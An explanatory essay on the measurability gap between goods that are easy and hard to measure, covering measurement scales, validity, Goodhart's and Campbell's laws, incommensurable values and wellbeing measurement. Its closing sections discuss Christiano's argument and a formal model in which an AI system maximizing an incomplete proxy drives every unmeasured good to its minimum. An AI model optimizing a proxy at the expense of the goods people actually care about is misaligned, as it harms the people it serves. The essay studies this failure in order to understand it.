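# The measurability gap: human values that can be measured and those that cannot

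## What it means to measure a good, and what the measurability gap is

The measurability gap is the difference between how well people can pursue goods that are easy to measure and goods that are hard to measure. Test scores, sales figures and reported burglaries are easy to measure because people can count them easily and soon enough to guide the next decision. Truth, understanding, a good life and legitimate government are hard to measure because no easy, quick and valid measure of them exists. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* dates the philosophy of measurement as a distinct field to the second half of the nineteenth century. Psychologists and economists supplied much of the subject's vocabulary during the twentieth, and researchers on artificial intelligence (AI) took up the problem because machine learning generally works by improving a score.

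In his 2019 essay *What failure looks like*, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who studies how to make AI systems do what people intend, contrasts goals that are easy to measure with related goals that are hard to measure. For example, persuading someone is easier to measure than helping them figure out what is true. He draws the same contrast between raising reported life satisfaction and helping people live well, reducing reported crime and preventing crime, making people feel certain and increasing their knowledge, and increasing wealth on paper and increasing effective control over resources. In ordinary conditions, the two goals in each pair tend to move together, so people accept the first as a sign of the second. But the first can improve without the second. A false argument may persuade better than a true one, and reported crime can fall because victims have given up on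 the police and stopped reporting.

Christiano argues that measurable goals are easier to pursue because they allow trial and error. Suppose someone wants to persuade Bob to vote for a candidate, Alice. The persuader can try many messages and keep those that work, or build a model that predicts Bob's behaviour and search for whatever would win his vote. Both methods require a quick way to score results. Now suppose the aim is to help Bob decide whether a vote for Alice would bring about the kind of society he wants. Nobody can try that a thousand times and keep the best results, because the outcome takes years and happens only once, and Bob never sees the society that the other candidate would have produced. In Christiano's account, progress on such a task requires understanding what one is doing and why it should turn out well. Data still help, but one has to understand the problem to know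 what to learn from them.

Machine learning makes trial and error far easier by letting people test huge numbers of strategies and search very large spaces of possible actions, so Christiano expects it to widen a gap that existing institutions already tend to produce. The gap would grow even if AI doubled people's ability to pursue hard-to-measure goods, as long as it multiplied their ability to pursue measurable ones by ten. Whether AI will widen the gap is an empirical question, and Christiano argues from examples, without data. His most doubtful assumption is that understanding will improve more slowly than search, since AI systems that explain and check things might speed up understanding too. He accepts that people can notice when a stand-in has failed and repair it, and he expects this to work for a while.

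*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) has since used "measurability gap" in a narrower sense, to mean the share of tasks that AI agents can carry out cheaply minus the share whose results people can afford to verify. That gap would close if verification became cheap enough. The gap between goods that are easy to measure and goods that are hard to measure is older and wider. Long before AI, a school inspector could count the pupils who recited a passage correctly more easily than those who understood it.

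### Measurement, constructs and proxies

Scholars disagree about what counts as measurement. In 1932 the British Association for the Advancement of Science appointed a committee to consider whether anyone could measure human sensation, such as the loudness of a sound as a listener hears it. Its 19 members still disagreed in their final report of 1940. Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, concluded that the real issue was the meaning of the word, and defined measurement broadly as "the assignment of numerals to objects or events according to rules". Michell (2004), in *History and Philosophy of Measurement*, defends a stricter definition, in which measuring means estimating the ratio between a magnitude of some quantitative attribute and a unit, as when someone finds that a table is 1.8 times as long as a metre.

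The choice of definition matters for social goods. A happiness rating from 0 to 10 counts as a measurement under Stevens's definition, but under Michell's someone would first have to show that happiness is a quantity. Stevens's broader definition is more convenient because it includes the numbers that governments and firms use and leaves open how good they are. Stevens was clear that calling something a measurement doesn't imply that it is a good one. In his view, a measurement is never better than the operations used to make it, and some of these are bad.

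A construct is what a measure is meant to capture, such as wellbeing, intelligence or democracy. Researchers do not observe these constructs directly but infer them from things like ticks on a form or votes in a box. A proxy is a measurable quantity that people use in place of the good they care about. Many official statistics are proxies by design. *Lessons Learned from the History of Social Indicators* defines an indicator as a set of statistics that can serve as a proxy for phenomena that cannot be measured directly, and notes that people often use the word for any data about social conditions. This looser usage does some harm because it hides the inference from the number to the thing it stands for.

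### Scales and the arithmetic they permit

Numbers that look alike can carry different amounts of information. Stevens classified scales by how much their values can be relabelled without losing information. By his rule, a calculation is appropriate only if its result holds under every relabelling the scale permits. The weakest scales, which he called nominal, use numbers only as names, like those on football shirts.

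An ordinal scale records only order. Suppose diners rate restaurants as poor, good or excellent, and a website codes these ratings as 1, 2 and 3. Restaurant A receives three ratings of "good", for an average of 2. Restaurant B receives two of "poor" and one of "excellent", for an average of about 1.7, so A ranks higher. The codes 1, 2 and 10 preserve the same order, but they give A an average of 2 and B an average of 4, which reverses the ranking even though no diner has changed an opinion. The median, or middle rating, puts A ahead under both sets of codes, so it is safe to compare the restaurants by median but not by average.

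On an interval scale, differences are meaningful as well. In degrees Celsius, for example, the step from 10 to 20 equals the step from 20 to 30, and one can average the readings. But the zero is a convention, so ratios are not meaningful. The ratio of 20 to 10 degrees Celsius is 2, while the same temperatures in Fahrenheit are 68 and 50, a ratio of 1.36.

A ratio scale has a true zero, so ratios between its values are meaningful. A four-kilogram bag weighs twice as much as a two-kilogram bag, even if both are weighed in pounds. One can add, subtract, average and divide the values, and a claim such as "10 per cent heavier" makes sense. Counts, such as the number of eggs or burglaries, are also on a ratio scale.

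Not all statisticians accept these rules. In *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, Velleman and Wilkinson object that people who use the scheme to guide statistical software ignore both the classical criticisms of it and several decades of work on data analysis. Stevens conceded that researchers often get fruitful results by averaging ordinal data, and he saw no good purpose in forbidding it. But he urged caution, because such averages are wrong to the extent that the steps on the scale differ in size. His position seems right. Averaging satisfaction ratings assumes that the steps are equal, and it is worth checking whether the conclusion depends on that assumption.

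The type of scale used for an attribute can also change over time. People could once only rank things as hotter or colder. Thermometers made differences in temperature measurable, and the later thermodynamic definition gave temperature a true zero. Similarly, the Mohs test only ranks minerals by which can scratch which others, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Measurement in Science* point out that other methods, such as those of Brinell and Vickers, allow hardness to be measured on a ratio scale. So if a good has only a crude scale today, that is weak evidence that it will never have a better one.

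### Reliability and validity

The number of reported burglaries is measured on a ratio scale, the strongest type, but may still be a poor measure of burglary. A measure is reliable to the extent that it gives the same result under the same conditions, and valid to the extent that it captures its construct and not something else. Two clerks counting from the same police ledger will get nearly the same total, so their count is reliable. But it is not a valid measure of crime if many victims never call the police, or if officers decline to record complaints. A survey asking a random sample of households about crimes against them would find many of the missing cases, though it would cost more and take longer. The difficulty of measuring crime is mostly practical in this way.

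Collecting more data can make a measure more reliable, but it doesn't make it more valid. Averaging many readings tends to cancel random errors, while an error that every reading shares remains. A ledger of reported burglaries leaves out the unreported ones however many entries it has. Reliability is also much easier to check, since one can measure again and compare the results. Checking validity requires an independent way to assess the construct, and none exists for wellbeing or democracy. An organisation can therefore spend years making a measure more consistent without learning whether it measures the right thing.

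Specialists disagree about what validity is. *Measurement Theory*, a text on psychological testing, describes two prominent accounts. For Samuel Messick, validity concerns whether the inferences people draw from test results are appropriate, while Michael Kane sees validation as building an evidence-based argument for a particular interpretation and use of the scores. On both accounts, validity depends on what people do with the scores. An arithmetic test may be a sound basis for deciding which pupils need extra help but a bad one for deciding which teachers to dismiss.

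### Goodhart's law, Campbell's law and the McNamara fallacy

A new use can spoil a measure that worked well before. The best-known statement of this came out of British monetary policy. Around 1970 the Bank of England asked one of its economists, Charles Goodhart, to find out whether he could predict the demand for money, meaning how much money people would hold, from their incomes and the interest rate. Goodhart (1997) recalls in *Whither Now?* that he found a fairly stable relationship, and that the Bank used his work as one argument for dropping direct limits on lending and relying on interest rates. It made the change in 1971. Over the next two years broad money, which includes interest-bearing deposits, grew far faster than the relationship implied, and the equation broke down within a couple of years of his estimating it.

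Goodhart attributes much of the failure to the reform. Once free of the controls, banks competed for deposits by offering better rates, and the old pattern of behaviour no longer held. Critics blamed lax policy instead, so the episode is not clear proof of either explanation. Goodhart also observed that such equations became unreliable in most developed countries between 1972 and 1974, and that the worst failure almost always involved the definition of money the central bank had chosen as its preferred indicator. In Britain, the equation for a narrower definition kept working.

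Goodhart's law comes from what he calls a "jocular footnote" for a conference in Sydney in July 1975. A bibliography from the Reserve Bank of Australia, which hosted the conference, identifies his paper on British monetary management as the first reference to the law. In its original form, the law holds that a regularity found in past statistics "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, drawing on Keith Hoskin's work on accountability, gave the more familiar version in 1997: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Her version is broader than Goodhart's, and more categorical because it omits "tend". In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) suggest that wider interpretation may have made the term ambiguous.

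Donald Campbell, an American psychologist who worked on evaluating social programmes, arrived at a related law at about the same time and arguably earlier. The more people use a quantitative social indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it, and the more it will distort the social process it was supposed to monitor. One of his cases concerned police departments whose superiors judged them by the proportion of crimes they solved. Some officers corrupted the figure by leaving complaints unrecorded until they had solved them. Worse, the measure corrupted justice, because a burglar caught in the act could earn a lighter sentence by confessing to other unsolved burglaries, including, it seems, some he had not committed.

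In another case, a school programme in Texarkana paid outside contractors according to their pupils' gains on a test, and the contractors taught the answers to specific questions on it. Campbell also compared Chicago's vote counts with its census figures. People trusted the census more, even though it had few safeguards and the vote count had elaborate ones. He thought they were right, because jobs, money and power had long depended on the votes, while little had depended on the census until recently. He described his evidence as mostly anecdotal and claimed that the law held for the United States "at least", though he thought Soviet experience with factory targets also supported it.

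The McNamara fallacy is the mistake of making decisions based on quantitative evidence alone. In a 1971 speech to sales executives, Daniel Yankelovich named it after Robert McNamara, the US Secretary of Defense from 1961 to 1968. Yankelovich described four steps. People first measure what they easily can, which is reasonable. They then disregard what they can't easily measure or give it an arbitrary number, then presume that it is unimportant, and finally deny that it exists. In early 1962, McNamara was reportedly listing metrics for the Vietnam War when an Air Force general, Edward Lansdale, told him to add an "x-factor". McNamara is said to have pencilled it in, then erased it when he learned that it meant the feelings of ordinary rural Vietnamese.

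Goodhart's law, Campbell's law and the McNamara fallacy describe different failures, though writers often conflate them. In Goodhart's monetary example, a forecast stopped working because banks and depositors responded sensibly to new rules, and nobody had to cheat. In Campbell's examples, contractors and police officers manipulated the numbers and damaged teaching and justice in the process. The McNamara fallacy can occur even when forecasts work and figures are accurate. Even if every count of enemy dead in Vietnam had been honest, a commander who looked only at the counts would have known nothing about the villagers' loyalty. The remedies also differ. An outside auditor or a secret set of exam questions can limit cheating, and a central bank can re-estimate its equation after the rules change, but no amount of auditing will add a measure of something that nobody thought worth measuring.

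## Goods that cannot be measured in principle and goods that are only hard to measure

Thermometers turned a rough ranking of hotter and colder into a precise scale. Whether a future instrument could do the same for wellbeing or legitimacy depends on why they are hard to measure. Sometimes measuring costs too much, takes too long or disturbs the thing being studied. In other cases, an attribute may not come in definite amounts, there may be no way to rank two options, a good may have parts with no fixed weights, or people may have to make a value judgment before they know what to count.

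The practical obstacles are the simplest. An examiner would learn more about pupils' understanding by talking with each one for an hour than by giving a multiple-choice test, but a school with a thousand pupils can't spare a thousand hours every term. A couple who rated their marriage every evening might change it by doing so. Cheaper surveys, faster tests and less intrusive observation reduce these obstacles much more than they reduce the others.

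### Attributes that may have no amounts

*Quantitative science and the definition of measurement in psychology* (Michell, 1997) uses a strict definition, on which measuring an attribute means estimating its ratio to a unit. This is possible only if the attribute is a quantity, and the paper sets out the structure a quantity must have. Length, for example, has this structure. Any two different lengths differ by a third length, and adding lengths gives the same total whatever their order or grouping. Between any two different lengths there is another, and the series has no gaps. Otto Hölder proved in 1901 that if an attribute has this structure, the ratio between any two of its magnitudes is a positive real number. Choosing one magnitude as the unit therefore assigns a number to every other magnitude.

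For Michell, the claim that an attribute has this structure is an empirical hypothesis that could be false. Scientists must therefore test whether an attribute is a quantity before they devise a procedure for measuring it. With rods the test is direct. If one rod exactly spans two others laid end to end, it should still span them when their order is swapped. Temperature allows no such test, because combining two cups of water at 40 degrees doesn't produce water at 80, so the evidence that temperature is a quantity is entirely indirect. Our inability to combine pleasures as we combine rods therefore doesn't show that pleasure isn't a quantity.

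Michell objects that psychologists skipped the first task. In the psychology library of a major European university, he found 44 books that defined measurement. Of these, 39 used some version of Stevens's formula, the assignment of numerals by rule, and none came close to the definition physicists use. The survey shows what textbooks taught but leaves open whether wellbeing is a quantity. If wellbeing had only an order, people could still rank lives as better or worse, but no questionnaire, however carefully designed, could supply ratios between them.

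### Options that resist ranking

Some options may be impossible even to rank. Two options are incommensurable, as the term is used here, when neither is better and they are not equally good. Some philosophers use the word in a weaker sense. Ruth Chang, in *Value Incomparability and Incommensurability*, applies it to things that share no unit of value, and notes that people can often still rank them. Justice and mercy have no common unit, yet a state's policy of proportionate punishment does more for the state's political legitimacy than a parking warden's mercy towards one driver.

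The main argument for the stronger kind of case is the small improvement argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* illustrates it with an example from the philosopher Joseph Raz, in which someone must choose between a successful career as a lawyer and one as a clarinettist. If the small improvement is a slight rise in the lawyer's pay, the premises are these:

1. The legal career is neither better nor worse than the musical career.
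2. The legal career with the pay rise is better than the legal career without it.
3. The legal career with the pay rise is not better than the musical career.

So the two original careers are not equally good. If they were, anything better than one would be better than the other, just as anything heavier than one of two equal weights is heavier than the other. The pay rise would then make law better than music, which contradicts the third premise. The first premise already rules out either career being better, so the careers are incommensurable.

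The reasoning is valid, so any doubt must concern the premises. It's hard to deny that the pay rise improves the legal career, provided it changes nothing else. The other two premises rest on a judgment about the case. They are plausible because a person torn between law and music usually stays torn when the law firm adds a few hundred pounds to the salary. If the two careers were exactly equally good, the extra money would make law the better choice. But people can feel torn for several reasons, and philosophers disagree about which of them applies.

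The careers may be incomparable, meaning that the only true statements about how they compare are negative, such as that neither is better. In that case, no single scale can measure both, because any two numbers on a scale are either equal or one is greater than the other.

Chang thinks this overlooks a fourth relation beside better, worse and equal, which she calls being on a par. Neither Mozart nor Michelangelo seems more creative than the other, and their fields are too different for them to be exactly equal. Her argument uses a series of sculptors, each slightly less creative than the last, that starts with Michelangelo and ends with someone plainly less creative than Mozart. Mozart is comparable with the last sculptor, and Chang argues that one small step along the series can't turn comparable artists into incomparable ones, so Mozart is comparable with Michelangelo too. The argument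 calls for caution because it resembles the ancient puzzle in which taking away one grain never stops a heap from being a heap. If she is right, giving each option a single number still misrepresents the facts, but people can compare the options and choose between them for good reasons. Wlodek Rabinowicz has proposed that two options are on a par when a person can rationally prefer either one, which would replace the single scale with a set of permissible rankings.

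Vagueness is a less exotic explanation. "Better" may have borderline cases, as "bald" does, so that one of the three ordinary relations holds between the careers but it is indeterminate which. *The small improvement argument* (2008) points out that the argument cannot distinguish incomparability from this kind of indeterminacy. John Broome goes further and argues that vagueness leaves no room for incommensurability. His case depends on the principle that if it is false that music is better than law, but not false that law is better than music, then law is better. He compares this to a pair of scales, which tip at the slightest difference in weight. Chang replies that the principle is plausible only for attributes that come in units, as weight does, and it is hard to believe that all values do. Other philosophers have published counterexamples to it. The vagueness reading can still be defended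 without the principle, because it requires no new relation. On this reading, building a single scale requires making "better" more precise than it is, and different ways of doing so would put the careers in different orders.

Finally, the chooser may simply not know which career is better. A correct scale would then exist, and more knowledge would help people fill it in, though they may be unable to get that knowledge. In *The case for comparability*, Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl argue on linguistic grounds that every comparative expression in natural language obeys one rule: of any two things to which the comparison applies, at least one is at least as good, tall or happy as the other. This rule would exclude both incomparability and parity, leaving vagueness and ignorance as possible explanations. In a companion paper, they note that ethicists widely reject the rule, while linguists who study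 comparatives widely assume it. Risberg and Carlsson (2024), in *In defense of value incomparability*, reply to the arguments that start from the principle that anything good is better than anything that isn't.

Raz's example can't settle this dispute, because all four explanations fit it. The practical lesson is much the same under each explanation: the example doesn't justify scoring law a 7 and music an 8. Incommensurability rules out only some rankings, however. A brilliant career in music is clearly better than a miserable one in law, and the two original careers are easy to rank by salary.

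Those gaps can lead people to lose money. A clarinettist who thinks neither music nor law is the better career might switch from music to law, then to a musical career slightly worse than her first, and then pay to get the first one back. Each step looks reasonable, yet she ends where she began with less money. Ranking the careers on a single scale would have prevented this, but so would sticking to a decision once made. Broome finds nothing irrational in the switches as long as she disowns her earlier choices.

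For some goods, refusing to compare them with others may be part of having them. Raz imagines someone offered a large sum to leave their spouse for a month. Most people would feel insulted, and he thinks they'd be right, because having companionship requires treating it as something without a price. He does not claim that companionship is worth more than money. People who choose the money need not be unreasonable, but they have chosen a life in which that kind of companionship is not available. Chang objects that this makes incommensurability depend on which social conventions a person takes part in. Even so, Raz identifies an obstacle to measurement that no instrument could remove, since a more exact price for companionship would be just as insulting.

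Elizabeth Anderson calls ranking all artworks by aesthetic value "foolish, boring, and stultifying", and argues that where a comparison has no practical use, there is no truth about which of two things is better. Chang agrees that comparing a Leonardo with a Picasso in the abstract is pointless. But a museum curator with room for only one has to compare their beauty, and can do so sensibly.

### Wholes without fixed weights

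A good may have several measurable parts but no overall measure, because no fixed rule combines the parts. Anna Alexandrova argues in *Is Well-being a Number?* that wellbeing is such a good. It includes things like happiness, health, achievement and friendship, and how much of each a person needs depends on that person's history and identity. She compares it to a stew, in which more of an ingredient doesn't always improve the dish. A scale for a whole population has to apply the same rule to everyone, so on her view it cannot measure wellbeing.

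Suppose a novelist works best alone, while her neighbour is miserable without company. One more evening a week with friends would help the neighbour but might set back the novelist's work. An index that gives each of them a point for that evening is wrong about one of them, and more precise data on how they spend their evenings won't correct the error.

In a 2017 book, Alexandrova credited this argument to the philosopher Dan Hausman. She later concluded that he had not made it, and she has invited someone to adopt it. Hausman does doubt that anyone can measure wellbeing in the way science and policy would require. *Is Well-being Measurable after All?* attributes his doubt to a demanding idea of wellbeing and a low opinion of existing questionnaires, and argues that neither justifies so much scepticism.

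Alexandrova accepts the stew argument for an individual's overall wellbeing but rejects it for the wellbeing of a specific kind of person in specific circumstances. Her example is the unaccompanied refugee children then making their way across Europe in winter. They are all different, and in that sense nobody can measure how their lives are going. But nearly all of them need safety, sustenance and care, and a child who lacks these has very low wellbeing, which can be measured. She calls an account of wellbeing for such a group a mid-level theory, because it is more specific than a general philosophy of the good life and more general than a biography. Medical researchers similarly design separate quality-of-life measures for patients with different diseases.

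Alexandrova's refugee example is convincing about severe deprivation, because a child without food or shelter is badly off whatever weights researchers use. It helps less in closer cases. If one child has a safe bed in an institution and another has a devoted aunt in a dangerous district, researchers can't tell from the list of needs which child is doing better. Alexandrova believes that within a specific group they can find non-arbitrary rules for combining the parts, but her example shows only that they can sometimes do without such rules.

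### Definitions that need a value judgment

In *Can the Science of Well-Being Be Objective?*, Alexandrova (2016) calls an empirical claim "mixed" if the definition of at least one of its variables presupposes a value judgment. "Long commutes go with lower wellbeing" is mixed because researchers must decide what wellbeing is before they can test the claim. She puts claims about political legitimacy and involuntary unemployment in the same class. Listing what refugee children need also requires a judgment about what is good for them.

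Daniel Kahneman and Angus Deaton found in 2010 that high income improved how people evaluated their lives but not their emotional wellbeing. Whether economic growth makes people better off therefore depends partly on which of the two a government decides to count. More accurate questionnaires would make both findings more reliable, but they would not help the government decide which to count.

In 1961 the philosopher of science Ernest Nagel proposed a way to keep such judgments out of science. Under his proposal, researchers studying commuting would say only that if wellbeing means life satisfaction, then long commutes go with less of it. Alexandrova replies that someone still has to choose the definition. Researchers could adopt the one used in the community they study, but its members disagree. They could test every definition, but there are too many, including wellbeing as knowledge of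 God and wellbeing as a meditative state. Or they could leave the choice to philosophers or voters. She thinks this fails because value judgments keep coming up during research, for example when a psychologist has to say which kinds of parental involvement are healthy. She also thinks it would waste what researchers have learned about values from facts. For example, developmental psychologists came to regard attachment as crucial for children because they knew how institutions harmed orphans.

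Alexandrova proposes instead that researchers state their value assumptions and check whether their finding holds under rival definitions. If it doesn't, a group that includes researchers and the people affected should deliberate about which definition to use. Britain's Office for National Statistics did something similar between 2010 and 2012, when it published possible measures of national wellbeing and asked the public whether the list was complete and properly balanced objective and subjective measures. The final set included both life satisfaction and life expectancy. Alexandrova admits that full deliberations would be expensive and might not work. Even when they can't show that a definition is correct, they can give people a reason to accept a number whose definition they had a chance to challenge, which may be enough for a government statistic.

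### The dispute over construct validation

Psychologists have a standard method, called construct validation, for testing whether a scale measures what it is meant to measure. They check whether scores on the scale are related to other things as they would expect from their theory of the construct. Scores on a good wellbeing scale, for example, should rise with scores on other wellbeing scales and with physical health, and should be unrelated to eyesight. Well-known life satisfaction scales have repeatedly passed such tests, and some philosophers take this as an answer to those who doubt that wellbeing can be measured.

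Lange and Grünbaum (2023), in *Measurement Scepticism, Construct Validation, and Methodology of Well-Being Theorising*, argue that the answer works only against some doubters. They imagine two theories of university students' wellbeing. In the first, wellbeing consists in developing one's abilities, and researchers measure it by asking about self-discovery. In the second, it consists in the balance of good and bad feelings, and they ask about those feelings. If the scores for feelings fit better with income, social life and reported life satisfaction, then by the logic of construct validation this supports the second theory of what wellbeing *is*, as well as its questionnaire. The method works only if theories are open to revision in this way. Nobody can observe wellbeing directly, so a good fit between theory and data is reassuring only if a bad fit could have led researchers to give up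 the theory.

Many moral philosophers would not let survey correlations decide whether a theory of wellbeing is correct. They think that argument, thought experiments and counterexamples settle what makes a life go well. A philosopher who believes that wellbeing is the development of one's abilities will conclude that a questionnaire about feelings measures something else. Fred Feldman held that life satisfaction questionnaires would measure the wrong thing even if psychologists fixed all their flaws. Construct validation can't persuade such sceptics, because it depends on the assumption that data may revise the theory, which they deny.

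Alexandrova's mid-level theories suggest a compromise, in which data may revise an account of wellbeing for students or cancer patients but not a general philosophy of the good life. Lange and Grünbaum answer that anyone who relies on argument to decide what is good for people in general has no reason to stop doing so for students. Another defence appeals to the history of thermometry, in which scientists improved their instruments and their understanding of heat together, using each to correct the other. The sceptic can reply that temperature, unlike wellbeing, involves no question about what is good.

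Lange and Grünbaum seem right that validation begs the question against this sceptic, but the sceptic has not shown that wellbeing is impossible to measure. A philosopher persuaded by argument alone that wellbeing is pleasure could still welcome a good pleasure scale. The dispute is about what evidence may settle the definition of wellbeing, so it leads back to the value judgments in mixed claims. Validation also leaves open Michell's question of whether an attribute has amounts or only an order. Lange and Grünbaum set that question aside and adopt Stevens's broad definition of measurement for the sake of argument. But a scale could show all the right correlations even if the attribute behind it had only an order. Whether researchers may average happiness scores depends partly on whether happiness has amounts.

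Alexandrova thinks the idea behind construct validation is sound, but she finds that in practice psychologists mostly test wellbeing questionnaires against similar questionnaires or easily observed behaviour. They leave out philosophical reasons for preferring one account of wellbeing to another because they regard these as unscientific. If two questionnaires are based on the same mistaken idea of wellbeing, a close match between them is no evidence that either is valid.

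### Comparing lives without starting from numbers

It may be possible to say which of two policies is better for people overall without units of wellbeing. Economists usually start by giving each person a "utility" for each outcome, a number that represents how good the outcome is for that person. *Ethics without numbers* (Nebel 2023) starts instead with what the numbers represent. How good something is for a person is not itself a number, just as height is not, since 1.8 metres and 180 centimetres are the same height. Starting from numbers also hides the difference between a change in wellbeing and a change of unit. If all the utilities in a table double, everyone may be twice as well off, or someone may have halved the unit.

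Nebel therefore works directly with levels of wellbeing and the relations between them. In the simplest version, the levels are only ranked, and one person's level can be compared with another's. Suppose the levels include wretched, poor, fair, good and excellent. Policy X would leave three people wretched, good and good, while policy Y would leave them poor, poor and excellent. One rule Nebel describes compares the policies without adding up people's wellbeing. It picks out a level, say poor, and ranks higher whichever policy puts more people above it. Here that is X, which puts two people above poor, while Y puts only one. If the policies tie, the rule compares the worst-off person under each, then the second worst-off, and so on.

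Earlier theorists thought that having only an order of levels left almost no choice of rule for ranking policies. Claude d'Aspremont and Louis Gevers showed in 1977 that, under four conditions, such a rule must give absolute priority either to the worst-off person affected or to the best-off. One condition is that the ranking of policies must stay the same under any change to the levels that preserves their order. Relabelling levels 1, 2, 3 as 1, 2, 10 changes nothing in anyone's life, but moving people from fair to good does, and Nebel argues that having only an order doesn't oblige anyone to accept the condition. His comparison is with a rock collector who wants only minerals above a certain level on the Mohs scale of hardness, and who still uses the scale only as an order. Nebel grants that there may be other reasons for the condition, though he thinks one can reasonably reject it.

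Combining gains and losses requires a richer structure. Suppose people can judge that one person's move from poor to fair is as large a gain as another person's move from good to excellent. If such comparisons are consistent enough, one can put gains together end to end, like stretches of time, and find how many copies of a small gain match a large one. One policy is then better than another if the gains it brings outweigh the losses. This is a form of utilitarianism that needs no utilities. Numbers can be added later as a notation, and more than one notation works. Four evenly spaced levels could be written as 0, 1, 2 and 3, with gains combined by adding differences, or as 1, 2, 4 and 8, with gains combined by multiplying ratios. The same policy is better under either notation.

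Nebel explores what would follow if wellbeing had these structures, without arguing that it does. His requirements for adding levels of wellbeing adapt Hölder's axioms, which Michell also relies on, so they need the same kind of evidence. *Three Conceptions of the Measurement of Value*, the abstract of a talk, suggests that such evidence is more likely to be found for comparing differences in intrinsic value, which people can plausibly do, than for adding values as we add lengths, which it calls implausible. Nebel also assumes that for any two outcomes, one is better or they are equally good, so his framework does not cover incommensurable lives. And someone has to judge where the special level lies. Nebel does show that comparing and combining wellbeing requires relations between lives, but not a unit, though those relations may be hard enough to establish.

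### Six goods and their obstacles

Truth and understanding, unlike the other goods in the table, are hard to measure mostly for practical reasons. Whether a bridge will hold doesn't depend on what anyone values, but finding out may take years, and for some claims about the past the evidence is gone. A patient examiner can learn a lot about whether a pupil understands fractions by setting unfamiliar problems and asking for reasons. Legitimacy is different because people who agree on every fact about an election may still disagree about what gives a government the right to rule. Most of the goods in the table face more than one obstacle to measurement.

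| Good | Main obstacles | What better instruments could do |
|---|---|---|
| Truth | Checking is costly or slow, and sometimes the evidence is lost | A great deal for claims that someone can check; nothing where no evidence remains |
| Understanding | Probing it takes time, and people must infer it from performance | A great deal, through longer and more varied tests |
| Wellbeing | Its parts have no fixed weights, its definition needs a value judgment, and it may not be a quantity | Detect severe deprivation and track specific groups; not sum up a whole life in one number |
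| Legitimacy | Its definition needs a value judgment | Measure its parts once people have agreed on a definition; not choose the definition |
| Beauty | Some works may be incommensurable, and an overall ranking has little use | Very little, though people can compare works for a particular purpose |
| Friendship | Putting a price on it may be incompatible with having it, and close observation may disturb it | Record contact and support less intrusively; not set a rate of exchange with money |

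## What happens to unmeasured goods when a measured one is maximized

A school that tries to raise test scores may damage its pupils' curiosity, depending largely on whether the two goods compete for the same hours and how hard the school tries. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) mathematically models an extreme case, in which every good competes with every other and optimization never stops.

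In the model, a state of the world is a list of numbers, one for each feature people care about. True utility is a single number for how good a state is overall, and it rises with every feature. A person wants a robot to improve the world but can't write down everything that matters, so the robot gets a proxy utility that depends on only some of the features. Every feature uses resources, and a state is feasible only if the total used stays within a limit. Each feature also has a minimum value. The robot moves through feasible states until the proxy is as high as possible.

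Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the robot settles on a final state, every feature missing from the proxy is at its lower bound. If a missing feature were above that bound, the robot could reduce it slightly without changing the proxy, then spend the freed resources on a feature that the proxy includes. This would raise the proxy, so the proxy could not have been at its maximum. The robot gives up the missing features only because they use resources that could raise the proxy, not because it is hostile to them.

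"Consequences of Misaligned AI" gives the example of a system that recommends content online. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community wellbeing, and true utility is the sum of the four. Their squares can add up to at most 100, so the best state has 5 of each, for a total of 20. Suppose the designers include only revenue and engagement quality in the proxy that the system maximizes, because community wellbeing is extremely hard to measure. If none of the four can fall below zero, the system ends with about 7.1 each of revenue and engagement quality and none of the other two, for a total of about 14.1.

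The proof depends on the assumption that every feature uses resources. Hungry pupils tend to do worse in tests, so a school that cares only about scores still has a reason to feed them. Cutting breakfasts would save money but lower scores, and the proof would fail. The theorem is therefore about goods that compete with the measured one, as music lessons may compete with test practice. It also covers proxies that nobody values for themselves. The philosopher Sven Neth points out in *Against Proxy Optimization* that if people care about one feature but maximize another because the two have usually gone together, the feature they care about still ends at its lower bound. This is one explanation of why correlations break down when people maximize a proxy, as Goodhart's law predicts.

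### An example with two goods

Neth illustrates the theorem with two goods, happiness (x) and beauty (y). True utility is x + y. A state is feasible if 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20 and neither good is below zero, so each extra unit of a good uses up twice as much of the limit of 20 as the one before. The best state is balanced, at about (3.32, 3.32), and has a true utility of about 6.64.

Suppose people can't measure beauty and maximize happiness alone. They end near (4.25, 0), which is worth 4.25. One route there from a start at (3, 3) looks like this:

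| Happiness | Beauty | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| 3.00 | 3.00 | 6.00 |
| 3.58 | 3.00 | 6.58 |
| 4.00 | 2.00 | 6.00 |
| 4.17 | 1.00 | 5.17 |
| 4.25 | 0.00 | 4.25 |

Happiness rises at first without any loss of beauty, because the starting point leaves some resources unused. After that, each gain in happiness reduces beauty by more than the last, and the final quarter of a unit lowers it by two units. Anyone watching only the happiness column would see steady progress throughout. But people who start at (2, 2), with a total of 4, end at the same point and are slightly better off than when they started.

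### When maximizing a proxy leaves people worse off

The theorem by itself doesn't show that anyone ends up worse off. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell add a condition called compactness. For every level of true utility, the set of feasible states worth at least that much must be closed and bounded. Roughly, someone who keeps changing the world in one direction must eventually reach a state that is either infeasible or worse than the chosen level. They prove that maximizing any incomplete proxy eventually pushes true utility down to any given level, however low, if and only if this condition holds, provided that some feature missing from the proxy can fall far enough.

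Neth finds this condition both too weak and too strong. It is too weak because of the proviso. The happiness and beauty example satisfies compactness, yet people who start at (2, 2) gain, because beauty can't fall below zero. The condition is too strong because it excludes every case with a limit on how bad things can get. One can rescale the example so that all utilities lie between 0 and 1 without changing the order of the states. People would still give up all the beauty, and those who started at (3, 3) would still regret it, but compactness would fail.

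He proposes two replacements. Minimal Balance holds if every best feasible state has some missing feature above its lower bound. Maximizing the proxy then can't lead to a best state. Actual Balance holds if some missing feature is above its lower bound now, and every feasible state with that feature at its lower bound is worse than the present. Maximizing the proxy must then eventually leave people worse off than if they had done nothing. Actual Balance holds at (3, 3), because no feasible state without beauty is worth more than 4.25, but it fails at (2, 2).

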